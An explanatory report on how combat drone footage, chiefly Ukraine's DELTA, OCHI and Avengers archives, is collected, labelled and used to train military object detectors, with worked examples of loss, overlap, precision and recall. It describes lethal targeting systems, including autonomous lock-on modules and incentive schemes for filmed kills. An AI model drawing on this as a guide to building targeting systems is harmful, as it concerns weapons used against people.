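# Combat footage as training data and the governance of military AI datasets

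## What combat footage is and how a model learns from it

Combat footage is video that armed forces record during military operations. Most of it now comes from reconnaissance drones that watch the front from above and strike drones that film their flight until impact. Soldiers first use the video to find targets, correct artillery fire and confirm hits. It can then be used as training data. People label what individual frames (still images from the video) show, and developers use the labelled frames to train models that recognise vehicles, weapons and soldiers in new video. Ukraine, which has fought a full-scale Russian invasion since February 2022, holds the best-documented archive of this kind. On 12 March 2026 its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that Ukrainian companies and allied nations could train models on it. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit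 Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, interpret the offer as a bid for leverage over richer partners. Governance here means the rules and checks that determine who may train on the data and who is responsible for the labels and the resulting models.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes combat data that includes video, photographs, sound and text. Daylight cameras give ordinary pictures. Infrared cameras record heat, so a warm engine stands out at night, and operators can judge whether a vehicle has run recently or been abandoned. A drone can also log telemetry, meaning its position, height, speed and heading. Radio measurements matter because both armies jam each other's drones. VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, shows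 the pilot the strength of the control signal and the noise around it. A Ukrainian network called Zvook uses microphones to detect low-flying drones and missiles. Software can turn a sound recording into a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, which a neural network can classify much as it would a photograph.

### Why the data were scarce

Armies have filmed wars from the air for decades, but training data was still scarce because they lacked labelled footage and footage of the right kind of war.

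American drone footage illustrates the labelling problem. In 2017 a single US surveillance drone could produce many terabytes a day, and Allen (2017) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a team of analysts working around the clock could review only a fraction of it. Nobody looked at most of the rest. That April the Pentagon set up Project Maven, its first attempt to bring deep learning into a combat theatre. Deep learning trains large neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers rather than hand-written rules. The project had won approval on the basis of a modest demonstration. According to Lawfare, a startup spent $120,000 training a model on unclassified drone video, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared.

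Project Maven began with 38 classes of object, according to the US Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. People labeled more than 150,000 images one by one for the first training sets. The first algorithms reached analysts in early December 2017, just over six months after the project began. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data-integration company Palantir took its place.

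Maven's footage came from a campaign against the Islamic State. Steckler and Winter-Levy argue that American and Israeli data of this sort, mostly overhead surveillance of weaker opponents, cannot replace data from a conventional war in which both sides fly many drones. They are arguing that Ukraine has bargaining power, and they concede that battlefield data lose value as a war changes. But CSIS found that in 2022 no commercial product could classify Russian equipment in drone footage, which supports their main point.

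Researchers outside the armed forces had even less data. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) created grey-scale, thermal and night-vision datasets for *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* because the existing set of drone images did not cover the varied conditions in which they wanted to test detectors. Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, noted in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* that access to operational imagery is often restricted. They built their detector from 959 photographs of military vehicles that they collected from the web.

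### How labelled frames train a detector

A computer stores a frame as a grid of numbers that give the brightness and colour of each pixel. A detector is a model that turns this grid into a list of boxes, each with a class ("truck", "howitzer") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The boxes it produces for a given frame depend on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training adjusts these weights to make the boxes more accurate.

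The search starts with human annotation. An annotator draws a rectangle around an object, such as a truck, and picks its class from a fixed list. Four numbers describe the rectangle: the horizontal and vertical coordinates of its centre, its width and its height. The training program then runs the detector on the same frame and compares the output with the annotator's labels. At first the output will be poor. The box may be too far to the right, and the model may give "tank" a probability of 0.6 and "truck" only 0.3.

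A formula called the loss turns that disagreement into a single number. *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026), a paper on training drone detectors without gathering their images in one place, gives the usual ingredients: one term for the class and one for the position of the box. In its simplest weighted form,

loss = a × (class error) + b × (box error),

where the developer chooses *a* and *b*. A common class error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. For the truck at 0.3 that is about 1.20. At 0.9 it would be about 0.11, so the loss falls as the model shifts its probability towards the annotator's answer.

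Next the program works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope.

One such step changes very little, so the program repeats it over batches of frames and passes through the whole collection many times. The TNO group started with a network already trained on large collections of ordinary images. They then trained it on their military photographs for 80 passes, with twelve images in each batch.

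The loss measures how far the model's predictions differ from the labels, not from what was on the battlefield. If annotators regularly mark burnt-out tanks as working ones, training will push the model towards the same mistake, and the falling loss will look like progress.

A large network can also lower its loss by memorising the training frames, which does not help it with new ones. Developers therefore hold some images back from training. Fokkinga and colleagues trained on 360 of their photographs, 24 for each of 15 vehicle types. They used another 150 as a validation set to compare versions of the model during training and keep the best one. The remaining 449 formed the test set, which they did not use for training or for choosing a version. Video needs a more careful split because neighbouring frames are so similar. A camera that records 30 frames a second and hovers over one tank for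 ten seconds produces 300 nearly identical images. If some are in the training set and others in the test set, the test mostly measures how well the model has memorised its training images.

### Overlap, precision and recall

Scoring a detector requires a rule for when a box counts as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted box and the annotator's box, divided by the total area the two cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

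Suppose the annotator's box is 40 pixels wide and 20 high, and the model draws one of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The shared area measures 30 by 20, or 600 pixels. Together the boxes cover 800 + 800 − 600 = 1,000 pixels, so the overlap is 0.6. Developers often accept anything above 0.5. In a small exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a simple detector reached a mean overlap of 0.758 on the test images, and 95% of the boxes passed 0.5. The same error reduces the overlap more for small objects. A sideways error of three pixels gives an overlap of 0.93 for a box 80 pixels square, but only 0.45 for a distant vehicle 8 pixels across, so the detection counts as a failure.

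Once each box has been marked right or wrong, the detector can be scored on precision and recall. Precision is the share of its boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real targets that it finds. If an hour of video contains 100 vehicles and the detector draws 90 boxes, of which 72 are correct, its precision is 72/90, or 80%, and its recall is 72/100, or 72%. It has raised 18 false alarms and missed 28 vehicles.

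The developer can trade one figure for the other by changing the confidence score below which the software discards a box. With invented but typical numbers for the same hour:

| Minimum confidence | Boxes drawn | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 170 | 85 | 50% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 72 | 80% | 72% |
| 0.8 | 50 | 48 | 96% | 48% |

A single accuracy figure doesn't show this choice, so researchers compare detectors across all settings using mean average precision. *Cognitive-YOLO* (2025), a paper on detector design, defines this in the standard way, as the area under the curve of precision against recall for each class, averaged over the classes. Counting a box as correct if its overlap was at least 0.5, the TNO detector scored 62.9 out of 100 after training on eight real photographs per vehicle type and 83.1 after 24. It scored only 26.6 with 2,250 computer-generated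 images and no real ones. Adding those same images to the 24 real ones per type raised the score to 87.9. Simulated images therefore helped as a supplement, but a few hundred real pictures were far more useful than thousands of simulated ones. The pictures were mostly close-up views, and Fokkinga and colleagues note that small or distant vehicles would be harder to detect.

Precision also depends on what the camera films. If the detector from the example processes nine more hours of footage, all of empty fields, and raises false alarms at the same rate of 18 an hour, recall stays at 72% but precision drops from 80% to 29%, because there are now 180 false alarms and the same 72 correct boxes. A precision figure therefore means little without a description of the test footage. Both precision and recall also treat a false alarm over a bush the same as one over a bus.

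### What the detector is connected to

The same trained detector can do quite different jobs, depending on what happens to its output.

In the mildest case, the boxes go to an analyst, as they still do in Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that possible targets in live drone or satellite video appear inside a yellow box on the user's screen. A person decides whether the label is right and, separately, whether anyone should attack. Both steps can now happen in one program, where the user picks a detected target, compares the available weapons and orders the strike. The United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. CSIS argues that such speed need not reduce rigour. Its main evidence is a series of exercises in which about 20 people matched the performance of an earlier targeting cell of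 more than 2,000. That result is impressive, but it is weak evidence of how carefully anyone checked a given box.

In terminal guidance, the software runs on the drone. The pilot flies to the area, finds a target on the video feed and confirms it, and the software steers the last stretch. In a demonstration that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law gave to CSIS, the pilot flipped a switch and a red square closed around a moving truck. One algorithm then tracked the truck, another flew the drone, and a neural network kept refining the target's outline. The software takes over because portable Russian jammers cut the radio link within roughly 200 to 300 metres of what they protect. A drone that locks on from farther out can finish the attack without the link. The pilot chooses the specific target before the lock. With some systems the pilot can still correct the course afterwards, but only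 while the signal holds.

US policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. People still decide whether to launch it, over which area, and which classes of object the software should look for, but they do not pick the individual vehicle or person. In early 2025, CSIS reported no such full autonomy on the Ukrainian battlefield, and in April 2026 Steckler and Winter-Levy still described drones that need no pilot as a prospect. Companies were openly working towards them. One, The Fourth Law, planned for pilots to launch a drone, assign it a point on the map and let the drone do the rest. Another, ZIR System, already sold a module that detects targets and locks on to them from a kilometre away. The object classes it recognises include infantry, tanks and civilian cars.

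At 80% precision, one alert in five is wrong. When an analyst has time to check the alerts, the wrong ones waste some attention, but when an alert itself triggers an attack, a wrong one leads to a strike on something that was not a target.

### DELTA and the path from camera to model

Most of the Ukrainian data pass through DELTA, the battle-management system of the country's armed forces. A volunteer group, Aerorozvidka, started it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas, and the defence ministry took it over in 2023. *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* (Bondar, 2024) lists its sources as drones, satellites, fixed cameras, sensors, scouts, allied governments, and informants in occupied territory. In August 2025, the minister ordered its use throughout the defence forces, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system has been deployed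 across all levels*. DELTA is useful for machine learning because each object on the map carries a classification, an image and a source, and because, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, the system never deletes data. Access to the software does not include access to that archive. When Germany signed up in November 2026 to become DELTA's first foreign user, the ministry stressed that no Ukrainian combat data would be transferred, UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Takes Its Battlefield-Tested DELTA System Global* reported.

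A drone's camera sends video to its crew, who can share the stream through Vezha, a video service inside DELTA. Several people watch at once and log what they see, such as a tank or an artillery hit. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* puts the volume at more than 50,000 video streams a month. Staff select frames from the recordings, and annotators draw boxes on them. These frames form the Avengers dataset, which has about 5 million frames and is named after the ministry team that also builds DELTA's detection software. Approved companies train models on selected parts of the dataset inside the ministry's platform. The data stay there, as Mukhina (2026) reported of the terms for British firms in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*. Developers check the model against separate validation footage. A model used on a drone must also be small enough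 to run on a cheap chip, in a module often smaller than a bar of soap.

The drone then flies and adds its own footage to the archive. The models need this new footage because they go out of date as the fighting changes. The Avengers team trained its first models on footage from roadside cameras. Those models worked while Russian columns were driving along Ukrainian highways in early 2022, but became much less useful once the columns withdrew. Acoustic models need updating too. When a new type of drone appears, the Zvook team takes about a week to collect enough of its sound, then retrains the model and updates the listening stations remotely.

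## How video and sensor data are collected at the front

Drone footage reaches the crew as a radio signal, which they can record on the ground. Some drones also store a sharper copy on a memory card, but a strike drone destroys its card when it hits, so an archive of those flights can hold only the footage that reached the ground before impact.

### From the crew to DELTA

Vezha, the service that carries live video inside DELTA, grew out of several improvised streaming services. The 411th Separate Battalion built a streaming platform for its own needs. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Kateryna Chernohorenko: The battlefield video analysis platform known as Vezha*, the ministry's innovation centre then developed a common version with two other streaming teams, Tube and Raven, and added it to DELTA in October 2024. By then, its users were identifying more than 4,000 targets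 a day in video from hundreds of drones.

By mid-2026 DELTA carried more than 75,000 streams a day, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026). That figure is hard to reconcile with Averre's (2026) report, in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*, that the Avengers detection software analyses more than 100,000 streams a month. If both figures count the same thing, the software examines fewer than one stream in twenty. But a feed that drops out and reconnects several times might count as several streams, so the real proportion could be much higher.

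Video is more useful to developers when it comes with metadata describing when, where and how it was recorded. With a date and a flight number, a developer can pick out winter footage, or put all the frames from one flight in either the training set or the test set. Crews supply much of this information when they report results. Fedorov told the Guardian, in *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* (2025), that uploads show which target a unit hit, where the target was relative to the front line and which drone the unit used. In early 2026, DELTA's drone management module, Mission Control, replaced two paper forms on drone missions and their results.

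BRDO's *The Ministry of Defence launches digital reporting on enemy damage in Army+* (2025) describes how units also report damage to the enemy through Army+, an app for soldiers. A unit records a damaged or destroyed object in DELTA, which generates a QR code. The code transfers the type of equipment and other details into the unit's daily report, and analysts at the ministry's Situation Centre check them. The app deletes its copy once the report is signed, but the original entry stays in DELTA.

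Much footage is lost or never recorded. Denys N., a pilot in the 152nd Jaeger Brigade, gives some of the reasons in *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025). A strike drone's video may cut out just before impact. The reconnaissance drone that should have filmed the result may have been busy correcting artillery fire, or the terrain may have hidden the target. Jamming can also break up the video, so footage is likely to be poorest where electronic defences are strongest. The article is an opinion piece based on conversations with a few soldiers, and it gives no figure for how much footage is lost.

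### OCHI and the size of the archives

Developers built OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system, in 2022 to show commanders the video from all the drone crews around them on one screen. Once units were using it, the team realised that the video could serve as a record of the war and began to store it. *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models* (Hunder, 2024) reported figures from OCHI's founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev. By December 2024, the system took video from more than 15,000 crews, had collected 2 million hours since 2022 and was adding five or six terabytes a day. Dmitriev thought that developers could use the footage to teach models tactics, such as the angles at which a weapon worked best, as well as target recognition.

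OCHI's current size is unclear. Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, wrote that the portal the government opened to allies in March 2026 held more than two million hours, with over five terabytes added daily. Dmitriev gave the same figures for OCHI eighteen months earlier, and an archive that grows every day cannot have stayed the same size. Ritters probably applied the old OCHI figures to a different system.

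Two million hours between February 2022 and December 2024 averages about 1,900 hours a day. At roughly that pace, OCHI would have passed 3 million hours by June 2026. Dmitriev's two figures are also reasonably consistent, since five or six terabytes a day would be nearly 3 gigabytes per hour of footage, a plausible size for compressed high-definition video.

In June 2026 the American data-labelling company Enabled Intelligence added more than 500,000 hours of Ukrainian footage to its commercial library, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Over half a million hours of drone footage* (2026).

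| Collection | Published size | Date | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCHI | 2 million hours, plus 5–6 terabytes a day | December 2024 | Stored video |
| Enabled Intelligence | More than 500,000 hours | June 2026 | Video in a company's library |
| DELTA | More than 75,000 streams a day | Mid-2026 | Video carried live |
| Avengers dataset | About 5 million frames | August 2026 | Labelled still images |

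These figures can't be added together because the same flight may appear in more than one collection. The DELTA figure also doesn't show how much video the ministry keeps. If the average stream lasted twenty minutes and took up as much space per hour as OCHI's video, one day's streams would fill about 70 terabytes, more than ten times OCHI's daily intake. The 5 million labelled frames would make only about 46 hours of video at 30 frames a second.

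### How a strike earns points

DELTA also receives video that crews submit as proof of a strike. Under the government's Army of Drones Bonus scheme, or ePoints, units earn points for strikes confirmed on video and exchange the points for equipment. The scheme began as a pilot in August 2024, and by April 2026 nearly 95% of the units that fly drones had joined, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment* (2026). Fedorov has presented the scheme as both a reward and a way to gather data, and the ministry says the verified records already support the training of AI models.

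The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) reports that each claim needs at least two supporting videos. One typically comes from the strike drone as it closes in, and the other from a reconnaissance drone that zooms in on the result. In a submission from April 2026, the first clip followed a Russian soldier who threw up his hands and began to run before the picture cut out. The second showed his body in the field.

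*Ukraine Launches Combat E-Points System* (Litnarovych and Frolova, 2025) reported that in July 2025 the government gave Brave1, its defence technology agency, the job of verifying hits and assigning points. Until then, teams from the digital ministry and the state communications service had checked the videos. Brave1 may not do all the verification, since Censor.NET's *Since beginning of year, defense forces have neutralized more than 260,000 Russian drones* (2026) credits the digital ministry's Innovation Development Fund with verifying this year's data on drones shot down.

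Averre treats the video evidence as a reason to believe the ministry's claim of more than 2 million drone hits between January and mid-November 2026. Two recordings make a false claim harder to sustain, but everyone who checks them works for the government that publishes the total, and none of these accounts gives the share of claims rejected. The Washington Post could not independently verify the clips it described. There is also no good evidence of organised cheating. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation* examined a video alleging that soldiers used stock or AI-generated clips to inflate their results, and found that the video named no authors and offered no proof.

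Averre notes that a confirmed hit shows only that the drone struck its target, which may not have been destroyed. The casualty figures also combine the dead with the seriously wounded. Training a model to judge the effects of a strike would require more precise labels.

A unit spends its points by logging in through DELTA to Brave1 Market, an online shop with more than 800 Ukrainian-made products, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine turned combat into currency*. The unit orders directly from the manufacturer, and a state procurement system handles payment and delivery. The goods, which supplement normal supplies, include drones, ground robots and jamming equipment, and in March 2026 the ministry announced that it would add components such as optics and navigation parts (Thomas, 2026, *Ukraine expands e-Points defence procurement system*). By November 2026 the marketplace had delivered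 more than 774,000 items. In June 2025, however, a company commander told Shevko that her unit had been waiting since January for drones it had earned.

### Whether points change what crews film

A unit that depends on points for part of its equipment has a reason to pursue and film high-scoring targets. In *How Ukraine Turned a Point-Based Rewards System Into an Effective Model*, Kabachynskyi gave some of the values in force in early 2025: 6 points for killing a soldier, 20 for damaging a tank, 40 for destroying one and up to 50 for a mobile rocket launcher. The government now keeps the values classified but still uses them to signal priorities. Baker (2026) reported in Business Insider that the rewards were steering soldiers towards higher-value Russian targets.

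In the scheme's first months, killing a Russian infantryman earned only 3 points, and Shevko found that some drone teams chased armoured vehicles while infantry came dangerously close to Ukrainian positions. After arguments at the monthly meetings of drone commanders, the military raised the value to 6 points and later to as much as 12. The reward for killing drone pilots also rose. In 2025 an officer complained that killing a skilled drone operator earned fewer points than killing an infantryman, but by May 2026 it earned twice as many.

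The official counts allow a rough test of whether such changes work. The President of Ukraine put the number of targets hit by drones in 2025 at 819,737, which matches the 820,000 reports that the ministry says DELTA collected over "the past year". Almost 240,000 of those reports concerned enemy personnel, an average of about 20,000 a month. The ministry made personnel a priority target around October 2025. The monthly figure for personnel was about 35,000 in December and slightly higher in March 2026.

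Given the timing, the new points may have added to a shift that was already under way. Their effect cannot be measured from monthly totals, because at least two other things also changed. Russian losses tend to rise in autumn and winter, when soldiers have less vegetation to hide in. Russia had also pulled its vehicles back from the front and was sending forward small groups of infantry, which is the reason Brave1's chief executive gave for changing the points.

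Soldiers have also become a smaller share of the recorded hits. They accounted for about 29% of the reports in 2025 and roughly 16% of the hits in 2026, assuming the ministry counted them the same way. Recorded hits on soldiers increased, but other categories grew faster. In July 2026 alone, units shot down about 60,000 Russian drones, each of which counts as a hit. The past year's collection has therefore probably been more useful to developers who want images of aerial targets than to those who want images of infantry.

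The scheme may have a stronger effect on which outcomes crews film. Crews earned twice as many points for destroying a tank as for damaging one, so they had good reason to keep striking and filming until it was destroyed. They earned nothing if it drove away undamaged. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has since widened the scheme so that units can also earn points for reconnaissance missions, according to its *Updated e-Points system*. This should bring in more footage that does not end in an explosion.

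### Heat, sound and radio

Infrared footage reaches the archives the same way as daylight video but is a poor substitute for it. Thermal cameras on small drones usually produce a coarser picture, and the contrast between a vehicle and the ground changes as both warm and cool. In Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, a developer working for Ukraine's National Guard said that tracking with a thermal camera at night and with an ordinary camera by day required separate training and testing. Heat also makes some events easier to see. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* lists explosions on thermal imaging among the things a military model has to learn from real examples.

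Fixed microphones, such as those in the Zvook network, record sound. They pick up whatever passes within earshot, whether or not anyone suspected a drone, so these recordings depend less on an operator's attention than video does. Sound is harder to label than video. An annotator can recognise a truck in a frame, but often needs a sighting, a radar track or a wreck from the same time and place to identify a drone in a recording.

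Radio records contain the frequency, strength and timing of signals, including jamming. They lose value quickly because both armies keep changing frequencies and equipment. Deborah Fairlamb, who invests in Ukrainian defence companies, told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine has the largest databases of acoustic and electronic-warfare data and knows far more about current jamming than anyone in the West. She has a commercial interest in this claim, but it is plausible after four years of fighting under heavy jamming. Neither the acoustic nor the radio data has a published size comparable to the figures for video.

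A video spoiled by jamming can be useful to developers of terminal guidance if the crew keeps it and notes the time and place, because it shows what a drone's camera captures as the signal fails. But under ePoints, the crew has little reason to send it in.

### What the archives miss

Any archive built from confirmed strikes will differ from the fighting itself, because some strikes are easier to confirm than others. For any kind of target,

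share of archive = share of strikes × chance of confirmation ÷ average chance of confirmation.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 60 of 100 successful strikes hit vehicles on open roads and 40 hit soldiers in woodland. If crews can confirm 80% of the vehicle strikes and 30% of the others, the archive gains 48 clips of vehicles and 12 of soldiers. Vehicles then make up 80% of the clips, although they were only 60% of the strikes. The pilots' accounts suggest that confirmation rates do differ in practice. A member of the 411th told Shevko that his unit flew ten or fifteen kilometres behind Russian lines, where it could not confirm strikes, so those missions did not count.

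Failed strikes are probably the largest gap in the data. Under ePoints a crew gains nothing by uploading a miss, so models trained on the submissions will see few of the moments when a pilot lost the target or a lock slipped onto a shadow. The hits alone are also little help in judging how well a drone works. The ministry confirmed 200,218 hits in June 2026, but nobody can calculate a success rate without the number of flights. Some units do keep records of their misses. The 7th Rapid Response Corps' *The Work of the “Apache” UAV Battalion of the 81st Airmobile Brigade* (2026) describes a battalion that records every flight and all the ammunition it uses, then reviews what failed at the end of the day. Mission Control could make this practice more common, since it logs missions as well as hits, although a log entry can't replace the video.

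Operators also decide where the camera points. A pilot usually launches a strike drone after someone has found a target, so the target sits near the middle of the picture and grows until the feed ends. A training set made mainly of such clips would contain little empty ground and few distant or half-hidden vehicles. Reconnaissance streams contain plenty of both, and in June 2026 DELTA carried about eleven streams for every confirmed hit. But reconnaissance crews also search where they expect to find the enemy, and a well-hidden howitzer may appear in hours of stored video without anyone marking it.

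The archives probably also overrepresent well-equipped units. A crew needs a second drone in the air to prove a strike, and a unit with more proven strikes can order more drones. Shevko heard that newer units struggled to catch up and that some commanders moved drones from quiet sectors to busy ones in search of points. Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands a drone regiment, blamed a minority of selfish commanders and said most units cooperated. Quiet sectors produce less footage, though a model may later have to work there.

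All this material is still scattered. Bondar found that Ukrainian volunteers had built 11 separate systems for tracking the battlefield before 2022. One of them, the artillery program Kropyva, spread to at least 90% of artillery units. In August 2025 the defence minister said DELTA would become "the only source for all data exchange", Janes reported. But in March 2026, after interviewing more than a dozen developers, drone makers and military insiders, Euromaidan Press found that data was still spread across units and databases and very uneven in quality. Recordings from different systems can differ in resolution, frame rate and the text overlaid on the pilot's screen, and someone has to reconcile these differences before training.

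Analysts told the same outlet that Russia was further behind, with a patchwork of systems and too little cloud storage to save all its drone video. But in October 2026 its defence ministry opened a shared archive of combat drone video to more than 40 developers, according to Kommersant's *Минобороны открыло разработчикам доступ к архиву видео с дронов* (2026).

Developers disagree about how much the unevenness matters. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works in Ukraine, credited its results partly to the volume of its training data, which included millions of videos. Another National Guard developer, who goes by "Walrus", said he rarely lacked raw footage. In his experience, good data and good labels mattered far more than the choice of model, and preparing them was among the slowest and most expensive parts of the work.

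## How frames are selected and labelled

Raw video becomes training data in several steps. Developers select frames, discard near-copies and settle on a list of classes. Annotators then draw the boxes, and ideally someone checks them. Most footage never gets that far. At 30 frames a second, the 2 million hours in the OCHI archive come to

2,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 30 frames = 216 billion frames.

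The Avengers dataset has about 5 million labelled frames, or one for every 43,200 frames (24 minutes of video) in OCHI. The two archives are separate, so this ratio gives a sense of scale but doesn't show what share of either one people have labelled.

### Choosing the frames

The simplest way to select frames is to keep one at a fixed interval, such as every second. A ten-second hover over a tank then yields ten frames instead of 300. These will still look much alike, so a program can compare them and drop the near-duplicates. In one common technique, the program shrinks each frame to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares, then records a 1 for every square brighter than the frame's average and a 0 for the rest. If the 64 digits of two frames differ in only a few places, the program keeps only one of the frames.

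Comparing frames by their 64-digit hashes is quick but crude. A soldier stepping out of a treeline may take up a few dozen of the two million pixels in a high-definition frame and may not change any of the digits, in which case the program would delete a frame the developer wants. Running an object detector first, and keeping any frame in which a bounding box appears or disappears, reduces this risk, but only for objects the detector already recognises.

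Near-copies add little because most of what they show is already in the dataset. Statisticians have a formula for samples that come in clusters, such as pupils from the same school. Applied to video, it is

number of independent frames = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where *n* is the total number of frames, *m* is the number from each flight, and ρ is the correlation between frames from the same flight. At a correlation of 0, two frames from one flight are no more alike than frames from different flights. At 1 they are identical.

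The ministry has not published these figures for Avengers, so this estimate relies on assumptions. Euromaidan Press reported Fedorov as saying that the frames came from "tens of thousands of combat flights". If there were 50,000 flights, 5 million frames would average 100 per flight. If the correlation between frames from the same flight were 0.9, the dataset would be equivalent to about 55,000 independent frames.

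| Flights | Frames per flight | Correlation | Independent frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 100 | 0.9 | about 55,000 |
| 50,000 | 100 | 0.5 | about 99,000 |
| 500,000 | 10 | 0.9 | about 549,000 |

Each row has the same 5 million frames. The formula describes how precisely a sample estimates an average, such as the average share of a frame that trees cover, not how well the sample trains a detector. A detector will learn more from a hundred views of one tank from changing angles and distances than from a single view, so the figure of 55,000 is not a count of useful images. But the formula does suggest that a developer with a fixed labelling budget should usually spread it over more flights.

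The choice of video matters as well as the choice of frames. CSIS found that software in Vezha ranks live streams by the number and intensity of the events they show, placing reconnaissance flights over empty fields lower. This helps an analyst who has to find a tank quickly. But if annotators took their frames from the events that operators log, the dataset would lack empty ground, much like one built from strike clips.

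Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has described what data it wants more of, but not its rules for selecting frames. Its *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* lists tanks camouflaged in forests and infantry fighting vehicles on dirt roads as difficult cases where training on new data had improved results.

### Choosing classes and drawing boxes

Annotators can only choose from the classes on their list. CSIS reports that ZIR System's targeting module recognises infantry and several kinds of vehicle, from tanks to minivans. If such a list has no class for people other than infantry, an annotator who sees a farmer in the frame can only mark him as infantry or leave him out. Marking him as infantry trains the detector to classify farmers as infantry, while leaving him out trains it to treat some people as background, with no visible rule for which ones.

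A longer list of classes lets annotators record more detail, but it requires more examples and sharper images. A vehicle eight pixels across may be recognisable as a vehicle but not as a particular type of tank. Annotators who have to name the type anyway will guess, and training treats their guesses the same as their confident answers. A sensible guideline lets them choose a broader class instead.

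The right classes also depend on what the model is for. "Jack", a developer for Ukraine's National Guard, told Euromaidan Press that detecting a Shahed attack drone at long range was a different problem from tracking a quadcopter at 200 metres. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes drones that navigate by matching images of the terrain, said that AI engineers given a mass of combat data would first ask what they were meant to do with it. Data for a navigation model must include the camera's exact position, while boxes around tanks are of little use.

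Annotators also need rules for drawing bounding boxes, such as whether to include a tank's gun barrel, whether to guess at the part of a truck hidden behind a tree, and whether five soldiers in a group get one box or five. Two careful annotators who follow different rules will draw different boxes, and a detector trained on both sets will learn an average of the two.

### Machine proposals and human review

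Software now draws some of the boxes that mark objects in each frame. *Z-FPV-v1*, a small public dataset of war footage, covers "waiter" drones, which land near a road and sit on low power until a vehicle passes. Its creators collected videos from social media and labelled a few key frames by hand. A tracking program called TransT then drew the boxes in the frames between, and people corrected them. The creators independently reviewed every label and settled disagreements by discussion.

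That is a high standard of review, but the dataset has only one class. Applying the same care to millions of frames would take a lot of labour. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators took an average of 44 seconds to draw a box around a pedestrian in a street image. At that speed, drawing one box in each of 5 million frames would take about 61,000 hours, or roughly 30 years of full-time work for one person. The study's most careful procedure, which combined boxes from several people and collected an average of 48 answers about what each box contained, took about 229 seconds per box, or about five times as long.

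Governments pay for labelling on a large scale. In 2025 the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, gave Enabled Intelligence a seven-year contract worth up to $708 million, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026). The contract covers labelling for computer vision in intelligence and surveillance, including parts of Maven.

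Machine proposals save time, but they also influence the people who check them. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) compared annotators who saw a suggested class with annotators who did not. For kitchen objects in everyday photographs, the suggestion raised the average probability of the suggested class by 16.8 percentage points. It produced no increase for street scenes in another collection. The researchers attribute the difference to how ambiguous the objects look and how easy the classes are to tell apart. If so, a suggestion of "howitzer" for a blurred shape under a net will influence annotators more than "truck" for an obvious truck, even though their independent judgement is most valuable for the blurred shape.

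Missing proposals may cause more trouble than wrong ones. An annotator can easily reject a bad box but must search the whole frame to notice a missing one. If both the software and the annotator overlook a hidden howitzer, the frame enters the dataset with the howitzer unlabelled. In training, a correct box over that howitzer then counts as a false alarm, and the program adjusts the weights to make such boxes less likely, so the next model will be slightly worse at proposing boxes for hidden howitzers.

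### The Avengers labels

The Avengers frames cover tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and aerial targets, including Shahed and reconnaissance drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Livingstone (2026) reported in September, in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, that the platform also held sensor data covering millions of object detections. It is not clear whether people or software made those detections, and if software did, they are closer to model predictions than to labels.

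The Avengers team began as volunteers, and the ministry never had enough staff to label the footage alone. CSIS found that other volunteers and teams from private companies shared the work. One annotation company, Label Your Data, says it labelled drone video for artillery correction in 2022 and 2023 with Ukrainian AI companies, startups and volunteers, but its account does not establish that those labels went into Avengers.

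Because so many groups were involved, the team wrote formal labelling standards. These cover resolution, season and metadata, among other things, so developers can filter the dataset or train on all of it. A drone manufacturer, for example, can ask for frames that match its own camera, resolution and flight altitude. Filtering improves the match but shrinks the sample, and a request for thermal footage of air-defence systems in snow might leave very few of the 5 million frames.

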